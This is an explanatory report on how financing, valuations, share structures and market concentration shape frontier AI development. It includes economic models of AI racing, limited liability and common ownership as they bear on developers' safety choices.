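# Money and power in frontier AI: how financing, valuations and investor interests shape which systems are built and how they are governed

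## What frontier AI costs, who pays for it and who decides

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training such a model takes a vast amount of computing capacity, or "compute", which mostly means specialised chips in large data centres. The developer then needs more of those chips to run the finished model for its users. Much of the spending comes early. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a developer pays for training before it knows what the model will be worth commercially, and then keeps paying to retrain, test and update it.

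Google can pay much of this cost from its established, profitable business. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business, so they depend on cloud companies, chip makers, lenders and shareholders. It is unclear whether those funders get only a financial return or also some say over which systems the companies build and which rules governments write for them.

The scale of AI spending is usually measured by capital expenditure, which covers things a company will use for years, such as buildings and chips, but not wages or electricity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion, compared with the roughly $1 trillion the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. The $828 billion figure is rough because it uses the top of the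 range where a company gave one, counts everything the five firms build, including Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out Oracle and all the smaller builders. The growth in spending is clearer. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend nearly three times what they spent two years ago.

### From chips to customers

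The chain starts with chips. Nvidia designs the processors that most AI data centres use, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. Google designs a rival chip, the TPU. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, another American chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic.

Most of these chips go to hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres and rent out computing. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is a newer one. It now includes the AI developer xAI, and it rents Nvidia-based capacity to Anthropic even though its own Grok models compete with Anthropic's.

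The frontier developers rent that capacity, except Google, which owns it. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated both the consumer and business markets until recently, and argues that only Anthropic and Google are still serious contenders. That seems premature, since Pejic also says that OpenAI's ChatGPT still leads among consumers. Meta and SpaceX also train large models but have a smaller following, while Microsoft and Amazon work mostly with other companies' models.

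Customers also pay for frontier AI, and businesses bring in more revenue than individuals, at least for Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use.

Payments move along the chain in the opposite direction. A law firm pays Anthropic to use a model, Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon pays for chips. For now, spending on building is well ahead of the money coming in. Of the five companies behind the $828 billion, all except Microsoft spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than they generated in cash from operations.

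Few of these firms work at only one stage of the supply chain. Google makes chips, owns data centres, trains models and puts them into its own search engine and phones. Like Amazon, it is also a supplier-investor, a company that sells computing or chips to a developer and owns or funds part of it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic, a model developer, plans to set up its own data centres.

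### What each funder puts in and what each can lose

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion. It raises $3 billion by selling shares and borrows the other $7 billion at 6% interest.

The shareholders have bought part of the company, with no promised return. They own whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. If the data centre turns out to be worth $16 billion, they have $9 billion, three times the $3 billion they put in. If it is worth $6 billion, they lose their $3 billion but no more.

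The lenders get $420 million a year in interest and eventually their $7 billion back, but no more than that even if the project does very well. In the bad case, with the data centre worth $6 billion, they are $1 billion short. Lenders therefore have little to gain from risk and something to lose, so a shareholder may well want the company to take a gamble that a lender would refuse.

Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, writes that lenders to AI projects increasingly want faster repayment, finished buildings rather than construction sites, and more collateral, which is property they can seize if the borrower stops paying. Brill runs bond investments at Invesco, a fund manager that may hold some of this debt, and so has inside knowledge of the market but possibly also a financial interest in it. Chip companies can be lenders too. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show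 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom finances the rent on Anthropic's chips at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it falls due.

A long-term customer contributes a promise of future spending rather than cash. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The commitment secures computing that might otherwise go to a rival and gives the supplier some assurance that a new data centre will have a paying customer. If AI earns less than expected, the customer pays for machines it doesn't need.

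Anthropic has made long commitments to its suppliers, but most of its own customers haven't made long commitments to it. Kahn reports that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign for several years with a fixed minimum. The suppliers' protection is also limited. Zinner explains that their contracts give them a right to payment but don't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. If it doesn't, the suppliers and their shareholders and lenders bear the loss.

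One company can also hold several of these roles at once. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, owns shares in it, has offered it further financing and buys its models. If Anthropic had a bad year, Google could therefore lose both orders and part of the value of its stake.

AI could disappoint its investors and still be very useful. Marciniak compares today's AI investment with the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Capital expenditure by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002, and WorldCom and many smaller firms failed. But demand for digital communication kept growing, and the fibre networks from the boom became part of the later internet. The parallel is imperfect. AI chips lose their value much faster than fibre does, but profitable companies with large cash flows are doing much of today's building, whereas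 indebted newcomers did a lot of it then. Marciniak also warns that people who never invested can bear part of the loss, for instance when an electricity company has built for a data centre that no longer needs the power.

### Shares, votes and the stock market

A share can carry a claim on profits, a vote on how the company is run, or both. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with the same claim on profits but no vote. Class N holders are "primarily strategic business partners", and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names Amazon and Google among them. Unequal share classes are no longer unusual. Of the companies that went public in the US in 2025, 41% had more than one class, compared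 with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

The people who supply the money can be quite different from the people who hold the votes. Anthropic's founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board, although it held only 26% of the company when the present structure took effect, slightly less than Microsoft, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Funders without votes can still have influence. Google, for example, can delay some of the financing it has offered Anthropic if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

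Both developers are public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company work mainly for its shareholders, but the law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. It doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

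An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a public stock exchange. It lets anyone buy the shares, gives existing investors a public market in which to sell, and gives the company a new way to raise money. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026. OpenAI has confidentially filed for its own IPO but remains private.

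A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, which is different from the money the company has. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed at $97.17 on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That implies about 18 billion shares in all, so trading in around a twentieth of the company's shares set the valuation of the whole company. Shortly before noon that day, the valuation had been $2.01 trillion.

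Even the closing value is uncertain. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion for the same day at practically the same price, which would mean only about 13 billion shares. The two counts presumably include different shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's charitable fund made up about 5% of the company, which points to the higher count.

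The main dates run as follows.

- 2015: OpenAI starts as a nonprofit.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit company with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft says in July that it will invest $1 billion, as Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) reported.
- 2021: Anthropic's founding year, according to Michigan Public (2026).
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI announces that its for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation.
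- 1 June 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces that it has sent US securities regulators a confidential draft of its offering papers.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

### Three claims about money and power

Arguments about money in AI tend to run three claims together.

One claim is that financing determines which systems companies build. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure sets the conditions for what AI can do, and AI's capabilities make economic gains possible. Expectations of those gains then attract more finance. Herrera presents this as a conceptual framework and does not test it with data. The loop also makes the claim hard to prove, because investors may be funding the systems that already looked most promising. OpenAI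 described a similar sequence in 2019. It said it had found that the most striking AI systems used the most computing power, decided to grow faster than planned, and then changed its legal form to raise the billions of dollars this would take. In that account the research judgement came first, though investors may still have determined which laboratories could act on it.

Another claim is that investors' interests shape what companies decide and what rules governments adopt. This is true only if someone decided differently because of what investors wanted or might do, such as a board choosing a release date or a legislature that feared losing investment. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, from December 2024, said that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Ten months later, all of the company's shareholders held ordinary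 stock. Investors seem to have got what they wanted, but a company that wants to reorganise also has reason to present the change as unavoidable.

The last claim is that power is gathering in a few firms. Marciniak argues that companies that control essential infrastructure can influence who enters the market, which questions researchers can pursue and the terms on which governments get access to AI. But smaller models, lower running costs, rented computing and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier to enter the market. Marciniak thinks they reduce dependence on big suppliers without ending it.

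Investors could shape which AI systems are built without influencing how companies or governments act, and the reverse is also possible. If they back only founders who already want to build the largest possible general-purpose models, their funding choices affect what gets built without any need to pressure a chief executive or hire a lobbyist. Investors could also push a company to release a model early or fight a safety bill, even if publicly funded laboratories would have built much the same models without private money.

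A few firms could dominate frontier AI without investors having much influence over them. A chip shortage could leave the field to the firms that ordered first, and founders with a majority of the votes might run those firms with little regard for their shareholders. The reverse is common in other industries, where hundreds of companies compete and all of them answer to investors. Commercial pressure might even be worse there, since a firm with thin profits and many rivals can't easily hold a product back. In that case, breaking up the largest AI companies would reduce their power but leave investors' influence unchanged or increase it.

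## Economic models of why few firms reach the frontier

Economists usually explain why some industries have hundreds of firms and others only a handful by comparing the cost of entering a market with the money to be made in it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) applies that idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition at the time of writing but see a strong tendency towards concentration.

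### Expensive to train, cheap to run

Training is a fixed cost, the same whether the model has one customer or a hundred million. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing alone for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Adapting a finished model to a field such as medicine costs far less, and so does producing each answer. A developer with more customers therefore has a lower training cost per customer. It can also sell the same model for editing text, checking code and planning holidays.

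*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) reduces the decision to train a model to one condition:

(price − running cost) × total use ≥ training cost

To break even, a developer has to recover the cost of training a model from the margin between price and running cost on each unit of use. Total use covers the model's whole life, with later use counting for less. Suppose training costs $1 billion and the developer earns $2 above running cost on every million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. It needs to sell 500 trillion tokens to break even. If a rival forces the margin down to 50 cents, it needs to sell 2,000 trillion while losing some of its customers to that rival.

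### How many firms fit

*Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) sets out the standard model of entry. Firms first decide whether to pay a fixed cost F to enter. Those that enter then choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. In the simplest version, with identical firms and suitable units, each of n firms earns S/(n+1)² before paying F, where S is the size of the market. Going from one firm to three cuts each firm's earnings from S/4 to S/16, because the newcomers take a share of sales and push down the price.

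Firms keep entering until the next one would lose money. Each firm needs S/(n+1)² to be at least F, so n+1 can't exceed √(S/F).

| Market size S | Entry cost F | √(S/F) | Firms that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 160 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| 640 | 40 | 4 | 3 |

In the top row, three firms earn 10 each and just cover their costs. A fourth would bring earnings down to 6.4 each. If the entry cost quadruples, the market supports only one firm, but if the market then quadruples too, it supports three again. So a high training cost doesn't produce a monopoly by itself. The number of firms depends on the size of the market (S) relative to the cost of entry (F), and it rises slowly, since going from three firms to seven takes a fourfold rise in S relative to F.

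Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year over 15 years. At that rate, the entry cost rises 27-fold in three years, and the market has to grow as much to support the same number of firms. They leave open whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

Their earlier draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), shows how hard this is to predict. It described a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, a market in which one firm can cover its fixed costs but two can't. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

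Customers weren't yet paying for all this. Korinek and Vipra put the whole generative AI market at $3 billion in 2023. Investors funded new entrants because they expected the market to grow, so for a while the number of contenders depended more on those expectations than on sales. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of digital platforms, when many entrants accepted losses because each hoped to dominate. Eventually the losses became unsustainable and only a few entrants survived.

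A market with low prices can still end up with few firms. In Polo's account, tougher price competition means fewer firms can cover their entry costs. In the extreme case, two firms with identical products undercut each other until the price covers only running costs, and neither recovers its fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra thought AI pricing in 2024 was close to this case.

S is also easy to overestimate. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which frontier models become a luxury product for difficult scientific work, long autonomous tasks and heavily regulated uses, while cheap open models handle routine coding and drafting. If that happens, only the premium part of AI spending would pay for frontier training. The cost of a frontier model would also roughly double each year, because in this scenario training compute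 grows 2.5-fold annually while hardware performance per dollar improves by only 10% to 25%.

### When firms choose how much to spend

The model above treats F as given, like the price of a factory. But AI developers choose how much to spend on training, and a larger market gives them a reason to spend more. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991) studied this kind of escalation in twenty food and drink markets across six countries. Firms in those markets chose how much to spend on advertising, much as AI developers choose how much to spend on training.

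Polo gives a simple version in which customers divide themselves among firms according to how much each firm spends, and γ measures how strongly they respond. Suppose γ is 1.5, the firms together earn 900 before this spending, and there is no other entry fee. With three firms, each earns 300 and chooses to spend all of it on keeping up with the others. With four, each earns 225 but competition pushes it to spend about 253, so one has to leave. If the market grows tenfold, all these amounts do too, and there is still room for only three firms.

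For γ between 1 and 2, the number of firms cannot exceed γ/(γ−1), however large the market gets. When γ is 1 or less, there is no such limit. In AI, the effect of market growth therefore depends heavily on how many customers insist on the best model. Growth makes room for more developers if most customers are happy with something slightly worse, but it mainly funds bigger training runs if most switch to whichever model is ahead.

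This kind of concentration can still be good for consumers. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, find that quality per dollar keeps rising in Sutton's model even as the number of firms falls. Their measure leaves out any political power that the surviving firms gain.

### Scarce chips, people and data

The entry model assumes that anyone with enough money can enter, but a new developer also needs inputs that established ones have already bought up. Few companies design or make advanced chips, and adding capacity is slow and expensive. Skilled people are scarce too. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to lure them away. Training more people takes years, and the people who would teach them are leaving universities. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose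 from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

Data has become harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Such blocking is a bigger problem for a company starting now than for one that gathered its text earlier. Google and Meta can use material from their own platforms. Developers can also generate artificial training data, but that takes more compute.

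Users also provide data. Their corrections can improve a model, which then attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra don't think this is the main source of quality gains. A ChatGPT user also benefits little when someone else joins, unlike a user of a social network. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, if each extra batch of data improves a model much less than the one before.

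### Owning several stages of the supply chain

Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, can lower prices. If a chip maker and a model developer are separate companies, each adds its own profit margin, while a combined company may charge less overall and sell more. Integration also protects a firm that has built something useful to only one partner, since that partner could otherwise demand better terms after the firm had spent the money.

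The danger is foreclosure, where a company withholds or degrades something its rivals need. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a firm that runs AI models for other companies' applications while selling an application of its own. The quality of each application is

Q = αq + (1−α)e

where q is the quality of the AI service that the application receives, e is the effort its maker puts in, and α is the weight of the AI service in the final product. Suppose α is 0.6. An independent developer with an effort of 0.9 and full service (q = 1) scores 0.96, while the owner's own application, with an effort of 0.6, scores 0.84. If the owner halves the quality of the service it gives the independent developer, perhaps by making responses slower, the better-made application drops to 0.66 and loses.

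Foreclosure costs the owner fees it would otherwise earn from the independent developer. It is more profitable when the owner's application has a high profit margin, and less profitable when the fees are high or new applications can enter the market easily.

Marciniak adds that a cloud company can keep scarce processors for itself and build its own model into software that people already use. It can gain this sort of influence without buying a developer outright. Korinek and Vipra observed in 2024 that Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider while also building competing models, which gave it a way to squeeze OpenAI. They suggest that competition authorities examine investments and exclusive contracts as well as mergers.

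Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily shift profits towards smaller firms. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) presents a model in which lower computing costs always benefit consumers and the company supplying the foundation model, but can hurt the firms that build on it. Those firms can lose because cheaper fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) pushes them all to spend more on quality to keep up with each other.

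### When a lead compounds

Korinek and Vipra also identify a force that digital platforms didn't have. A lab with the best internal model can use it to write code and develop the next model, so it may improve faster than its rivals. In the extreme case, a model could improve itself without human help and leave everyone else far behind. Korinek and Vipra say this requires that further progress not become harder too quickly.

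A lead compounds when the leader's research advantage adds to the gap faster than copying reduces it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader is six months ahead, its better tools widen the gap by 50% a year, and copying by rivals closes it by 30% a year. The gap then grows by 20% a year and is more than ten months after three years. If copying closes 70% a year instead, the gap shrinks to about three months over the same period.

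The research advantage is larger when AI does much of the research and the leader has enough chips to test the resulting ideas. If experiments have to wait for chips, extra ideas help less, and a rival with more computing power could keep up. Copying is faster when researchers publish their work and change employers, or when rivals can buy access to the leader's best model. Most labs shared their findings fairly freely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Korinek and Vipra report that competition has since ended this openness, which makes catching up harder.

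A leader could protect its advantage by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then lose sales that could help pay for the next one. That would probably be harder for Anthropic or OpenAI than for Google, which has profits from other businesses. Investor pressure to earn revenue might therefore help rivals catch up, by pushing leaders to release their best models. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could deliberately help rivals catch up by requiring labs to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools, but acknowledge that this could be unsafe.

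### What copying does to the market

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) distinguish between two kinds of control that can protect an innovator, control over the knowledge behind the product and control over "complementary assets", the things a firm needs to turn that knowledge into a business. In AI these assets include computing, systems for serving millions of users, private data and safety procedures. Azoulay and colleagues expect the knowledge to leak but the assets to keep the market concentrated.

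Their main example is Llama, a model that Meta offered to approved researchers in early 2023. About a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on a public forum. Within a month, outside developers had made versions that followed instructions better or needed less computing power. By the end of the year, 30% of new language models from startups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. But the leak didn't stop customers from adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

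The case that copying will win has grown stronger since then. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts this forecast with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training costs usually leave out trial runs, so the contrast is probably overstated. Reaching a level of performance is also cheaper once someone else has shown that it is possible.

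Developers can also train a new model on a rival's outputs. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, treat this as an old problem with information, which costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy. Competition therefore pushes its price towards zero, and its producers struggle to recover their costs.

In the entry model, cheap copying lowers F for followers, but it also lowers S for the developer at the frontier, who has less time to charge a premium before a cheap equivalent appears. Copying could therefore bring many more firms into AI while leaving fewer that can afford to advance the frontier. Azoulay and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that a large company giving away its models would reduce profits from foundation models and push innovators into applications.

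Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, written from the perspective of Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, says that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the revenue. That may mean they are mostly used for cheap tasks, though the revenue share doesn't include any effect they have on what closed developers can charge.

Customers can also divide their business among several developers. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose "routers", programs that send each question to the model best suited to it. Several of them work at Martian, a routing company. Routing would help a small developer whose model is excellent at, say, tax law but unknown to most users. It also makes it easier to leave a model that has fallen behind. Routing leaves room for many firms if different models are best at different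 things, but if one model is best at nearly everything, it could send that model even more of the business.

Polo describes the theory of contestable markets, in which the threat of entry alone keeps a monopolist's price low. If the monopolist raised its price, a rival could enter, undercut it and leave without loss. This only works if the rival can recover its investment when it leaves. An AI developer can rent out or resell chips, but it can't recover the money spent on a training run that produced an unwanted model.

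The case for a small number of frontier developers looks stronger than the case for a single one. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that a standard index of concentration in the market for running language models fell by about half in three years, which fits poorly with the 2023 prediction of natural monopoly. The paper still describes a market dominated by a few large firms.

### Whether fewer firms would be safer

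Korinek and Vipra warn that competition policy and safety policy may conflict. Open release helps competitors, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Competition can also lead developers to cut corners on safety research to get ahead. They write that governments may have to give up some of the benefits of competition if AI becomes dangerous enough.

Agreements are also easier to sustain among fewer firms, as Polo shows for price-fixing. Suppose n firms share the gains from an agreement equally every year. A firm that cheats takes the whole gain for one year, then the agreement collapses and no firm gains anything more from it. Cooperation holds if each firm values next year's money at least (n−1)/n as much as this year's. This threshold is 50% with two firms and 90% with ten. The same reasoning could apply to an agreement to delay a risky model, but it also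 means that firms that can coordinate on safety can more easily coordinate on prices.

In AI, the agreement could break down even between two firms, because two of Polo's assumptions might not hold. He assumes that the other firms notice cheating after one period, but secret training might go unnoticed for longer. He also assumes that they can then punish the cheat, but if a lead compounds, a developer that cheats might gain an advantage that its rival can never reverse.

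A government can inspect three companies more easily than three hundred, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge the view that large firms with reputations to protect may be more responsible than small ones. But they expect strict safety rules to strengthen the leaders, which can best afford to comply, much as European privacy law increased concentration among web service providers. When leading developers set up a forum to write safety standards, some people considered it responsible self-regulation, while others thought the incumbents were choosing rules that newcomers would struggle to meet.

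Concentration can also leave fewer outsiders able to check a company's work. Marciniak cites research showing that purely academic teams have become less common in the fields that need the most computing, including foundation models, which may reduce independent scrutiny. Quirke and colleagues argue that frontier companies have an incentive to under-test their models and under-report the risks because they are rushing to win a market in which the winner takes nearly everything. Their argument therefore applies most strongly while several firms are still competing for dominance. Two firms with secure positions might take more care than six that each expect to either win a monopoly or go bankrupt.

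Secure market positions bring other dangers. A fault in a model that everyone uses affects everyone at once, and customers have no alternative. Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI comes to do most intellectual work, concentration will give the companies that control AI unprecedented power, well beyond the economy. Having few developers is therefore most likely to help safety when outsiders can't cheaply reproduce the dangerous capability, the developers can verify each other's conduct, and the government has its own experts and doesn't depend on any one company. It is most likely to do harm when only employees of the company selling a model can test it.

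## Theories of how investors' interests shape safety decisions and regulation

A developer can take more risk than the public would want even if it has no rivals and its managers judge the odds correctly. Its owners collect the profits when a gamble pays off, while other people bear much of the damage when it doesn't.

### Limited liability

If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, its victims can't normally claim the rest from its shareholders, who can lose only what they put in. This rule is called limited liability, and it lets people invest in a business they don't run without risking their homes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses the legal status of AI agents, compares limited liability to a subsidy for entrepreneurship and notes that some legal doctrines still expose owners to claims.

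Suppose a developer can build a model slowly or quickly. The slow plan has a 0.99 probability of success and pays 100 if it succeeds. The fast plan has a 0.95 probability of success and pays 130 if it succeeds. Under either plan, failure pays nothing and costs outsiders 2,000.

| Plan | Value to investors | Expected harm to outsiders | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 | 79 |
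| Fast | 0.95 × 130 = 123.5 | 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 | 23.5 |

Investors prefer the fast plan by 24.5, although it leaves society as a whole 55.5 worse off.

The fast plan raises the chance of failure by four percentage points. Investors would prefer the slow plan only if each failure cost them at least another 613 or so (24.5 ÷ 0.04), slightly under a third of the harm. Court damages, lost future profits and losses on their other investments would all count towards this.

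Limited liability restricts how much courts can deter developers from taking risks. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay for all the harm. A developer with 1,000 in other assets would lose everything in a failure, so the slow plan is now worth 89 to its investors and the fast plan 73.5. A developer with only 200 in other assets would still choose the fast plan, which is worth 113.5 to its investors, against 97 for the slow one. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the damages it owes. The theory therefore predicts that rich developers will be more careful than poor ones in a similar position. If Google took the same safety shortcuts as a startup with almost no assets, limited liability would explain little.

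Shareholders rarely choose between such plans, so their interests matter only if managers feel pressure to serve them. Albergotti (2026), in *The real reason not to IPO*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as former research laboratories that once worked without pressure from Wall Street analysts. But investors can put pressure on a company long before it lists its shares. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that startups with large losses have to keep growing or lose their backers, so they worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster.

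OpenAI and Anthropic offer a rough test of whether the stock market adds to this pressure. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered a listing "ill-advised", while Anthropic was pressing ahead with one. If stock market pressure matters, Anthropic should now become less cautious relative to OpenAI. Such a change would still be weak evidence, because the companies differ in so many other ways.

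### The race to be first

Competition makes the slow plan less attractive, because a rival may finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a single contest between n teams. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

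A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. A high value of the parameter µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team's own AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

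s = µ/(en)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. Extra teams reduce safety because each of them wins less often, and so has less reason to care whether its own AI would work.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
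| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous here when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

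Investors don't appear in the model, but they could affect e. An investor who owns shares in only one developer gains nothing if a rival succeeds and, because of limited liability, does no worse in a disaster, so in purely financial terms e = 1. An investor with equal stakes in every developer would have an e of about 0 and want full safety. Google, which competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, is somewhere in between.

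The contest happens only once, so no team can reward a rival for being careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption and lets two firms change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model leaves out harm to anyone else, so any restraint comes from self-interest.

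The result depends on the danger of racing, measured as a rate of disaster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and all-out racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome is possible, and the firms may race even though both would earn more by slowing down together.

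With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, which means that much smaller dangers are enough to make firms hold back. But if safety research is already too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the risk.

Information about rivals' capabilities has the opposite effect here from its effect in the 2013 model. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, one can build up a lead before the other responds, which makes a slowdown harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger. This account seems closer to the real industry, where developers release models repeatedly and watch each other closely.

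*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race game. Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This supports the idea that competitive pressure encourages unsafe development, though a simple game is very different from decision-making in a company.

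*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that leaders of the largest laboratories said in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. It argues that the money already committed to computing is a bet on speed and prevents the companies from slowing down. The race model predicts the leaders' statements, but a company that wanted the government to hold back its rivals might say the same. Stronger evidence for the model would be developers spending less time on testing when a rival is close behind. If a developer with a comfortable lead rushed just as much, the race would be a poor explanation.

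### Owners of the whole market

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 in the S&P 500. If an AI disaster damages banks, hospitals and power companies, the fund loses money on all of them. In *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* (2009, first published in 1996), Hansen and Lott argued that shareholders like this want each company to maximise the value of the whole portfolio rather than its own value, including by limiting the harm it does to the others.

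Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, uses this idea to explain why large investors press oil companies to cut emissions. In one hypothetical calculation, the fund manager BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, which lowers their share prices by 20%. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on the two companies but avoids $9.7 billion of climate damage to its other holdings. Condon admits that the calculation is oversimplified.

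In the example of the slow and fast plans, a fund that owns the same percentage of the developer as of every other listed company prefers the slow plan if the other companies bear more than about 31% of the harm. If they bear half, the shareholders of all the companies together get 89 from the slow plan and 73.5 from the fast one. If the other companies bear a quarter, the fast plan is better for shareholders, at 98.5 to 94.

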